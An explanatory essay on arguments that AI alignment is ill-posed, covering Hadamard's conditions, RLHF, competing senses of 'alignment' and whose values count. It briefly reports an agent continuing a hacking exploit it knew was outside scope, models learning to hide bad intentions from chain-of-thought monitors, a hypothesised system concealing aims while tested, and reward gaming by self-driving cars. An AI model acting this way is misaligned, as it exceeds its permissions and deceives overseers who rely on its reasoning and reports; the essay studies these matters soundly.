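# Arguments that AI alignment is an ill-posed problem, and what they got right

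## What alignment means, and what makes a problem ill-posed

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Large chatbot developers work on it, and many people who fear that advanced AI could slip out of human control regard it as the problem on which everything else depends. Some critics have objected that nobody has stated what would count as aligning AI with human values, and that stating the problem better would turn it into one or more different problems, or show that there is no problem to solve.

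*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) makes three claims. The first is that alignment is not well defined, because human values vary between people, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. The second is that even if someone fixes a concrete target, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. The third is that even if a system met its target, it could still cause harm once it interacts with other systems, people and institutions.

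None of the three was new, and Großmann cites the earlier work. In 2018, Eckersley used impossibility results from social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's rankings into one) to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether its actions will cause harm. Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that nobody can understand a technical component apart from the social system around it. Großmann connects the three by adding that success at one level does not carry over to the next.

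The thesis is also milder than the title. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and says that much alignment research is useful. "Not solvable" here means that nobody can guarantee good behaviour across all the open-ended conditions a system may meet after release. This mainly challenges people who hoped for such a guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, and Großmann quotes it as an example of the view being criticised. Others who worry about extinction have already stopped talking about "solving" alignment. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, rejects the phrase "solving alignment" because current methods are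 known to be unreliable, and asks how aligned is aligned enough.

### From Wiener to the chatbots

Concern about alignment predates the term. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) in the 1940s, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity, learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener was troubled by the combination of incomplete instructions and speed. When a machine acts too fast for people to step in, he wrote,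 they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Writers on alignment still quote this sentence as their starting point, but several critics dispute its assumption that there is a purpose which "we" really desire.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute later became MIRI, made the first long attempt to design for the problem, under the name "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined this as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He asked which behaviour would count as friendly and conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. Part of his remedy was to let the answer depend on facts. In his example, two parties on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on. If both ultimately want fewer accidents, a friendly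 traffic controller can settle the dispute by sending cars to whichever side has fewer. He admitted that he could think of no interesting real issue that people argue so cleanly. Two years later Bill Hibbard, another writer on safe AI, objected that the analysis ignored the political process (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*).

The term "alignment" entered the debate about AI in late 2014. That November, in a talk for the website Edge titled *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of a machine takeover a myth. He argued that it enriches an elite, much as religions have enriched priesthoods, and distracts from the political question of how to stop people doing harm with dangerous devices (Lanier, 2014). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied on the same site that the danger lay in machines that choose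 very well by a measure that does not match human values. In one of the first public uses of the phrase, he wrote that researchers would need to solve "the value alignment problem".

It is unclear who coined the term. In an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to the institute in 2014, but when another participant asked Russell, he denied coining it. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October of that year and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI deliberately left out the word "value" so that readers would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem. According to an answer in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in 2002, to little notice. The same answer says that Yudkowsky took up the term in 2015 and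 the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, and that a widely read newsletter and a web forum put it in their names in 2018. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the exact phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016.

Researchers did not agree on what alignment meant even after the term became popular. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) proposed a narrow sense, which he later renamed intent alignment, in which an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned under this definition if it bought them because it thought that person wanted apples. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It was unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what the operator wants" was even more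 problematic. At the end of that year, Carroll (2018) surveyed the field in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found no single accepted definition.

Work on language models then made "alignment" an engineering term. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, described models whose answers were untruthful, toxic or unhelpful as "not aligned" with their users. The word's associations changed quickly. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the companion to the blog post on solving alignment, describes a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment" and not the crazy safety stuff. Its author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Jha and colleagues now count three senses in use: doing what developers and users want, not worsening society, and not pursuing aims that lead to a seizure of control.

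### How developers shape a language model

Most of the objections concern some step in making a chatbot. The first step is pretraining. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program feeds it text, much of it from the internet, and after each prediction adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. The procedure scores only prediction, so helpfulness and honesty count only as far as they help predict what people wrote.

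OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was a model at this stage. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of a user who typed a short list of English fruits with their French names, ending with "Apple" and no translation. The user could expect GPT-3 to add "Pomme". Plain instructions did not work the same way, because GPT-3 continued text rather than following orders. This gap between what the model could do and what it did when instructed convinced many engineers that alignment was a separate problem from capability.

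Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the compliance. In the InstructGPT version, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people judge which is better. From these judgements the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how people will choose:

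P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that about 73% of judgements will favour A. Finally, the language model answers many new requests, and the developer trains it to give higher-scoring answers, subtracting a penalty from the score when its behaviour moves far from what it was before. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as a developer optimises harder against such an approximation, the quality of the answers, measured by a better standard, first rises and then falls.

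Critics could object to two features of the formula. The first is harmless: only differences between scores count, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The second is less harmless, because the scores can hide disagreement. If half the judges strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores are equal, just as they would be if no judge had a preference.

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. A model, rather than a person, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Other variants mainly change the training method. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the language model directly on the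 comparisons, without a separate reward model. Since about 2024 developers have added long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They also put filters and monitors around the model after release. Großmann points out that RLHF, direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI all require the model to generalise from a finite set of judgements, examples or principles to situations that its training did not include.

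### Ill-posed, wicked and merely hard

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out conditions that a mathematical problem should satisfy to describe a physical process. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* gives the modern form for the problem of finding an unknown x such that A(x) = y, where A is a known operation and y is a measured result. The problem is well-posed if every y has at least one x (existence) and at most one (uniqueness), and if ever smaller changes in y bring ever smaller changes in x (stability). A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

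Straight lines illustrate the first two failures. No straight line passes through three points that do not line up, so existence fails. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so uniqueness fails. Stability can fail when we calculate a car's speed from a recording of its position. Suppose the recording has a wobble with an amplitude of one millimetre and an angular frequency of 10,000 radians per second. Speed is the rate of change of position, so the wobble adds an error of up to 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 metres per second. A wobble ten times smaller and ten times faster adds the same error, so the error in the speed can stay at 10 metres per second however small the error in the position becomes.

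A problem can pass all three tests and still turn a small error in the input into a large error in the answer. Notes from Florida State University call such a problem ill-conditioned. For example, if a line is drawn through two points a millimetre apart, moving one point sideways by a tenth of a millimetre moves the line by about a metre at a distance of ten metres.

Mathematicians long treated ill-posed problems as pathological. According to TU Berlin, that lasted nearly half a century, until the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed a systematic way of solving them between the 1940s and the 1960s. The method is to ask for something slightly different. Instead of demanding an x that reproduces y exactly, one looks for the x that makes

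‖A(x) − y‖² + λ‖x‖²

as small as possible. The first term measures the misfit with the data, the second penalises extravagant answers, and λ sets how much misfit to accept for a tamer answer. For the standard linear case the new problem has exactly one answer, and a stable one. But the data no longer settle everything. Somebody has to choose the penalty and defend the choice.

A proof that alignment is ill-posed would show that any answer rests on an added assumption, which researchers need to explain. It would not show that alignment is meaningless or hopeless. RLHF already contains one such assumption, since its penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour plays much the same role as the second term in Tikhonov regularization.

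Hadamard's conditions apply to alignment only by analogy, because nobody has written down the operation A. The data are what people say, choose and write. The unknown is a target for the system, or a system that meets the target. Existence fails if there is no such target or system. Uniqueness fails if the same data support several quite different answers. Stability fails if a small change in the data, or in the people who supply them, leads to a very different system.

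A problem can be difficult without being ill-posed. Finding the prime factors of an enormous number can be too hard for any existing computer, but the problem is well-posed because the factors exist, there is only one set of them, and anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

Some critics mean something else again by a badly stated problem, closer to what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, writing about public policy in 1973, called a "wicked problem". Each way of stating the problem of poverty, such as low wages, poor schools or bad health, already contains a proposal for solving it, so nobody can finish stating the problem before starting work on it. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule like checkmate in a chess puzzle, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Tikhonov's remedy doesn't help here because it needs an equation to amend.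 Großmann concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge that no verification of a model can settle permanently, which is much closer to a wicked problem than to an ill-posed one.

### Four groups of critics and nine arguments

The objections come from people with little else in common. Scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how technologies and societies shape each other, hold that we should assess the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the artefact together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. The philosopher Travis LaCroix reaches a similar position through economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance problem of deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. AI ethicists object that alignment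 directs attention to the wrong problems. The Australian ADM+S Centre, for example, has published the charge that alignment is a speculative lens that misses the harm current systems do.

Researchers influenced by embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and a place in the world, doubt that anyone can insert goals into an intelligence from outside. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in the 2022 Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, concluding that without a better understanding of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem". Machine learning practitioners tend to doubt either that the feared machines are anywhere near or that any test could certify a real one.

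Nine arguments recur among them. In five, the objection is that alignment fails one of Hadamard's conditions, though the fit is sometimes loose. In three, the dispute is over what should be aligned, and in one it is over the motives behind the question.

| Argument | What it denies | How |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment" names several problems | Uniqueness | Different aims share the word, and progress on one can set back another |
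| People disagree about values | Uniqueness | The same humanity supports many targets, with no neutral way to choose |
| Preferences do not capture values | Existence | No ranking of outcomes sums up what a person cares about |
| Objectives do not stay fixed | Stability | Values shift over time, and AI systems help to shift them |
| Goals need a living body | The object being aligned | A machine has no goals of its own to bring into line |
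| The problem is premature or imaginary | The object being aligned | The dangerous system does not exist and may never do so |
| Nobody can guarantee alignment | Existence | No method can certify a system for every situation |
| Safety is not a property of the model | The object being aligned | Harm arises from deployment, institutions and interaction |
| The framing serves its sponsors | The good faith of the framing | Talk of alignment draws attention away from power and present harm |

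The test for judging these arguments should not depend on whether we like the critics who made them. An objection exposed a gap if it identified an assumption that alignment research relied on and later had to drop, defend or state openly, whether or not researchers credited the critic. An objection dissolved if its premise proved false, or if it no longer applies once the problem is restated. Some objections have so far done neither and remain open.

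Quanta Magazine's column combines a judgement about the machines of 2022, that they did not yet grasp humanlike concepts such as kindness, with a claim about definition, that nobody can state the alignment problem without a theory of intelligence. Better models can overturn the judgement without affecting the claim about definition. Restating a problem can also pass a question to someone else without answering it. Christiano's definition of alignment excludes working out what is right, so the objection that people disagree about what is right does not apply to it. The disagreement remains, and is left to whoever gives the system its orders.

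## Whether "alignment" names one problem

Several critics have argued that the word "alignment" does not identify a problem, which it must do before anyone can ask whether alignment is solvable. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue that the usual description, a gap between the goal a designer gives a machine and a catastrophe the designer did not want, also fits cattle farming, since people wanted meat and got methane as well. It also fits the combustion engine and Netflix's recommendation system, which Netflix built to predict what viewers would like and which led to binge viewing. They argue that if all of these are alignment failures, every technology is unsafe, and "a theory that cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably vacuous".

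They still saw reason to worry, but only about learners that change the world during training because the change raises their score. This excludes learners that fit a fixed body of data and cause trouble only later, when people use the result. Their example of a worrying system is a chatbot that keeps learning from hundreds of millions of users and is rewarded for making people happy. It might learn that duller people are happier and steer its conversations to make users duller. They also proved that most machine learning then in use fell outside their definition. But people who worry about what recommendation systems do to society may consider binge viewing exactly the kind of case they mean by misalignment, and under this definition they would need another word for it.

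In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued that "aligned with human values" is an empty signifier, a concept they borrowed from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed meaning, so people with different aims can all support it. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but writers have taken alignment to mean matching people's wants, motives, stated or idealised preferences, or norms of conversation, and even to mean preventing a far-future catastrophe.

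Developers have to decide what "alignment" means when they collect data, because somebody must write instructions for the people who compare answers. Kirk and colleagues sorted those instructions by whether the developer asks a broad question, such as which answer is better, or names particular traits, such as honesty, and by whether the developer defines the terms in detail or lets each rater interpret them. For one of its chatbots, Google named safety as a trait and defined it using the company's own AI principles. In 2022, Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let raters interpret the words for themselves. On one public website, visitors vote for the better of two chatbots without being given any traits or definitions.

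All three methods yield data on human preferences, but disagreement between raters means something different in each. A rater who dissents has probably made a mistake if the developer set a standard, but if the developer wanted each rater's own view, the dissent is part of what the developer was trying to learn. Kirk and colleagues found that one OpenAI team treated disagreement both ways on a single page, describing the judging of summaries as subjective and then calling disagreement "noise" that more labels might partly average out.

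Research on alignment still often leaves its target unspecified. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators used titles and abstracts to label what each paper was trying to align its system to, and their most common label was "underspecified". Some of the papers may define their target in the full text, but when the reviewers read part of the collection closely, they found that researchers often left open whose values they meant and rarely justified their choices. The ambiguity is greater outside the field. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people in public debate, while technical work usually substitutes something narrower, such as a reward model. A minister who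 hears that a model is aligned may therefore believe that its engineers have promised more than they have.

### Six problems under one name

Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute that drew on internal notes by Tushita Jha, made a different complaint. The trouble with the word, on this view, is less that it is vague than that it biases how people think. People who work on AI risk use "the alignment problem" for at least six aims:

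- preventing AI agents from taking over;
- making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people;
- making systems good at solving problems as specified;
- having them strengthen human agency rather than erode it;
- getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, meaning a numerical score for everything people care about;
- bringing about good long-term outcomes for society.

Anyone who speaks of *the* alignment problem has in effect chosen one of these and assumed that solving it would solve the rest. The assumption may be right, but it needs an argument, and the phrase makes the argument easy to skip. In Grietzer's example, mainstream researchers regard improving task performance as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss it as ordinary capabilities research with a safety label. To make progress, each side would have to explain how it thinks better task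 performance affects the risk of takeover.

The essay mainly criticizes what it calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California that consolidated it in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI agent has either a human utility function or a motive to take over, so teaching machines human values is both necessary and nearly sufficient for a good future. Grietzer denies both claims. People are kind and helpful to friends without knowing everything their friends want, so complete knowledge of someone's values is not necessary. Nor is it sufficient, since a machine could understand human values without caring about them.

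The comparison with friends is limited, because friends seldom have enough power to make a misunderstanding irreversible. A second criticism seems stronger. The Berkeley Model treats the choice of values as separate from the technique for instilling them, as if one could develop the technique first and choose the values later. But some values may be easy to instill with one training method and nearly impossible with another, in which case choosing a method narrows the choice of values. Grietzer also objects that the model ignores the markets, states and companies that will shape what people build. He grants that the model rests on serious arguments and that by 2024 it had become somewhat less influential in technical research.

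### What is aligned, and to what

Jha and colleagues gave this complaint a more testable form. Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word must say what is to be aligned and what properties it must have. They found that researchers disagree about the first as much as about the second.

| Sense | What is to be aligned | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour on particular tasks | What its developers intend |
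| Social judiciousness | A system in use, in its social setting | Some outside standard of what is good |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of a very capable future system | Aims that do not lead to a seizure of control |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second if it also makes people addicted or polarised. Whether a model is aligned in the second sense depends on who uses it and for what, so the question means little for a model sitting unused on a disk.

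The definitions behind the table are broader than its labels and distinguish the problems less clearly. Jha and colleagues count a system as failing at task reliability whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, which would make a chess program misaligned each time it missed the best move. This removes the distinction between what a system can do and whether it does what it is asked, a distinction engineers had noticed through GPT-3. The definition of takeover avoidance is also broad. It covers any model that optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, which, read literally, includes the click-maximiser.

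### When one sense gets in the way of another

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently. People who want reliable tools and people who worry about misinformation both want less of this. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover might hesitate. The system they fear hides its aims until it is strong enough to pursue them, which requires an accurate picture of its own situation, including whether it is being tested and who is watching. Training that makes a model better at getting facts right may also make it better at this. The same improvement can therefore look like progress to people who fear incompetence and like added danger to people who fear a competent system with the wrong goal.

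They also find a source of conflict in what developers check. "It does only what we want" and "it does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but in practice a developer checks the first against a list of tasks, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, illustrate how a model can be built to do better at what developers want and still do more of what they don't want. Both were built to reason better, but they hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people.

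Even one sense of "alignment" can cover conflicting goals. Some face recognition systems have made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. A critic concerned about unrepresentative training data will ask for more varied photographs, while a critic concerned about how the police use face recognition may not want it improved at all.

The hallucination example rests on argument, and Jha and colleagues list as an open question how often reducing hallucination increases the abilities a scheming system would need. Reducing hallucination could also help with oversight, since a model that reports facts accurately may be easier to supervise. They cite a better example from OpenAI. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for bad intentions in this written reasoning can teach it to conceal them while it continues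 to misbehave. The visible reasoning then looks better, but people monitoring it for hostile aims lose a warning sign.

Jha and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ideal could unite the three senses, which they compare to "red all over" and "green all over". Nothing can be both red and green all over, but a system could be reliable, be good for society and have no aim of gaining power, all at once. A drug that lowers blood pressure may also strain the kidneys, but that doesn't make health an incoherent idea. The examples do show that the ways of pursuing the three can conflict, and so can the priorities of people with limited time and money.

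A more modest objection is that the conflicts are rare and the senses mostly converge in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible. They agree, for instance, that filtering harmful material out of training data serves several aims with few drawbacks. But convergence can fail even for tests by outside evaluators, which sound equally uncontroversial. A test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers gives no information about demographic bias, and vice versa. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the senses, so an official who orders an alignment audit could get the wrong one. Jha and colleagues say they have found no published argument for broad convergence, but they have no measurement against it either, so how often the senses conflict remains open. Even with broad convergence, the problems would remain distinct, just as cholera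 and typhoid are distinct diseases even though clean water prevents both.

### Calling it misaligned afterwards

An ambiguous word causes more trouble when people use it to explain past events. Großmann notes that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that "what the user intended" may refer to the instruction, the goal behind it, the consequences the user expected, or an outcome the user would have approved of. After a disaster, someone can nearly always find a reading on which it was unintended. "The system was misaligned" then cannot turn out false. It also explains nothing, because the harm is the only evidence for the misalignment that supposedly caused it.

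Großmann imagines an AI system that in 2000 invents the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which human researchers published only in 2017. Such a system might well have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of 2000. If transformers later contribute to severe harm, a critic who judges by consequences must say that the system was misaligned all along, although nothing about it has changed. The critic must also decide how long to wait before judging, since the verdict could differ between 2010, 2030 and 2100.

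His remedy is to fix the target in advance, and he compares it with the law of negligence. A court that follows this principle asks whether an action was acceptable given what people could have known at the time, as well as whether it ended badly. If developers state the target before release, people can distinguish an aligned system that does harm by accident from a misaligned one that happens to do none, which are easy to confuse in hindsight.

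Developers have begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports from the preceding six months. Großmann cites it as an example of defining misalignment to include unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not harm follows. He also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the agents noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. This behaviour can be called misaligned without estimating the damage.

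Fixing the target is harder when nobody foresaw the failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a fleet of self-driving cars whose software is rewarded for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day the cars all stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and cruise the highway empty. This meets the written target perfectly, because nobody wrote down that the cars should carry people. If the target is only what the developers wrote, the fleet is aligned, which is absurd. If it also includes whatever the developers would obviously have objected to, somebody has to decide in hindsight what was obvious. The same difficulty arises in negligence law, where judges have to decide afterwards what reasonable care required. Großmann's remedy therefore reduces the reliance on hindsight but cannot remove it.

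Some verdicts will also stay in dispute because people disagree about the values at stake. Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026) carries the abstract of a proposal to recognise a third category, "debatable alignment", alongside alignment and misalignment. This is more honest than forcing a yes or no, provided that people say what the debate is about. An investigation can help resolve a disagreement over what a system did, but it won't end a disagreement over whether that was good.

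### Christiano's narrow definition

Christiano addressed the vagueness in 2018 with a narrower definition, which requires only that a system be trying to do what its operator wants. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research. His model was a human assistant who is trying to help but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Better knowledge would make the assistant more competent, but not more aligned.

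Intent alignment excludes the cows and the combustion engine, because they are not trying to do anything. It also handles the transformer example, because a system that was trying to help its operators in 2000 remains aligned whatever others did with its invention. In Jha and colleagues' terms, the thing to be aligned is the system's motives, as in takeover avoidance, and the target is what the operator wants, as in task reliability. Intent alignment therefore doesn't fit neatly in any row of their table, though they never claimed the three senses were the only ones.

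Christiano chose the narrow definition partly because he thought the problems it left out were less urgent and would need different techniques. Other researchers objected that this drew attention away from important dangers. A system that means well might still give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or convince them with arguments that are wrong, and these dangers are no smaller if they are called failures of competence. Christiano later agreed that he should not have used a definition to argue about priorities, but still wanted a separate name for the narrower problem so that people could compare its importance with that of the others.

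The harder objection concerns the word "trying". Suppose a system infers what people want from their behaviour, but has a mistaken theory of how behaviour reflects wants, and so arrives at a completely wrong goal. One observer will say that it is trying to do what its operator wants but is badly misinformed, and another will say that it is pursuing something else. They may agree about every action the system takes, so behaviour alone will not settle the matter. They need an account of what it means for a machine to have a motive, and the definition does not supply one. The definition narrows the problem, but it leaves cases like this one undecided.

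### Several problems, some of them well posed

LaCroix proposes treating value alignment as a class of problems with a common structure. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, such as an employer, delegates work to another whose actions may not serve the first party's interests. LaCroix applies this idea to AI and identifies three axes along which alignment can fail. The system's formal objective may not capture the true goal. The people responsible may be unable to see or check what the system is doing. There may also be several principals with different interests, so that a system serves its owner at the expense of the people it affects. Success on one axis does not guarantee success on another. For example, a system with a perfectly specified objective may still be impossible to monitor.

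This is useful as a checklist, but the complaint about cows and cars applies to it as a definition. LaCroix says that the problem can arise whenever the objective is wrong or one side knows something the other does not, and that is true of nearly every delegated task.

An ambiguous problem is different from an ill-posed one. "How far is Paris?" has two answers if one person means the French capital and another means the town in Texas, but asking which one they mean settles it. Hadamard's conditions apply to a problem only after someone has stated it. The strong form of the charge, that the word "alignment" is too vague for there to be any problem at all, therefore fails once a speaker says what is to be aligned with what. Some senses of the word may then turn out to be well-posed and others ill-posed.

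Some narrow versions of task reliability have a well-posed target. If a company wants an agent to take only actions on an approved list, the target exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the list changes slightly. Takeover avoidance also has a fairly clear target, because almost nobody wants machines to seize control, though there will be borderline cases, such as a system that gradually gains influence because people keep handing it over. The main difficulty is finding out what a system is aiming at and whether it will keep aiming at it, which makes the problem hard rather than ill-posed.

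Social judiciousness is less well defined, because the table gives its target only as "some outside standard" without saying which one. Two people could agree on everything a recommendation system does to its users and still disagree about whether it has made society worse. The critics were right that this is a gap. Researchers had often written as though "human values" specified the standard, and the review by Dönmez and Falenska suggests that many still do. Separating the senses of "alignment" makes it easier to see that the standard is missing, but somebody still has to choose one.

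## Whose values count

Somebody has to choose the missing standard, which raises two objections. The authority objection is that developers have already chosen the values their models follow, and that calling these "human values" hides who chose them. The existence objection is that no consistent set of human values exists. Critics often conflate the two because both begin with disagreement, but either can be true without the other. For example, a dictator could impose consistent values without any right to do so, and a fairly elected assembly could find that its members' values conflict.

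### Six things a system could follow

Even with one person and one machine, "values" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets for alignment. Work on whose values a system should follow often starts from his list.

| Target | The system does | Why this is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold |
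| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or I may mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be addicted, or used to having too little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Theft may be good for me |
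| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Somebody has to say which individual or society |

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him lose ten kilos in a month. If the assistant follows his instructions, it writes him a diet. If it follows his revealed preferences, it notices that he orders pizza most evenings and suggests a pizzeria. If it follows his interests, it tries to persuade him to lose the weight more slowly.

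Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, because a principle can combine the other targets. For instance, a system might follow its user's directions except where this would harm someone else. But someone still has to choose the principles, and Gabriel must address which ones to use and who has the right to select them. A system could serve everyone's interests with extra weight for the worst off, act as a virtuous person would, or put human relationships first. Letting the system learn from examples doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from.

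### Who did the choosing

A small group of people supplied the values for the first widely used chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to any broader notion of human values. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. The researchers' preferences also counted, because they wrote the instructions that the contractors followed.

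A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had left several questions open in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), including whether a system should be aligned to users, developers or humanity. They hoped that progress would not require certainty about any of these questions, since nobody was likely to reach it. This is a sensible attitude for engineers who want to get started, but when a developer hires raters, it still chooses whose values count.

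In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers say what they mean by values and whose values they mean. They started with four influential papers on training models from human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the co-authors annotated the papers. Two of them read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, and they could answer "not applicable" where the paper was unclear. They then discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements.

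The table gives the main results and how often the annotators agreed. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Names no group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
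| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The correction matters because most answers were lopsided. Two people who each answer "no" nine times in ten, at random, will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Lopsided answers also lower kappa, so a low value does not prove that the annotators were guessing. But they agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static, so the 53% figure is weak evidence. They agreed only slightly more often (54%) on whether a paper assumes one basic value or several. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

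There are other reasons for caution. All four starting papers are about learning from people's comparisons, so we should expect the papers citing them to rely on preferences. Some of the counts also conflict. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers stated how many human raters they used, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, but the collection contains only 94 papers.

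The finding that most papers don't define values is easier to believe because Dönmez and Falenska found much the same in a different, larger sample. The finding that they name no group is also plausible, but the omission isn't always an oversight, since a paper about preventing catastrophe has less need to name one. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 OpenAI paper in which Burns and colleagues argue, under the heading "No need to solve human values", that one can stop a very capable model from causing a catastrophe without settling what everyone values.

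Failing to specify whose values a model is aligned with does more damage when someone sells the model. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. A buyer would have learned more by asking whose values the models were aligned with than by relying on the company's description.

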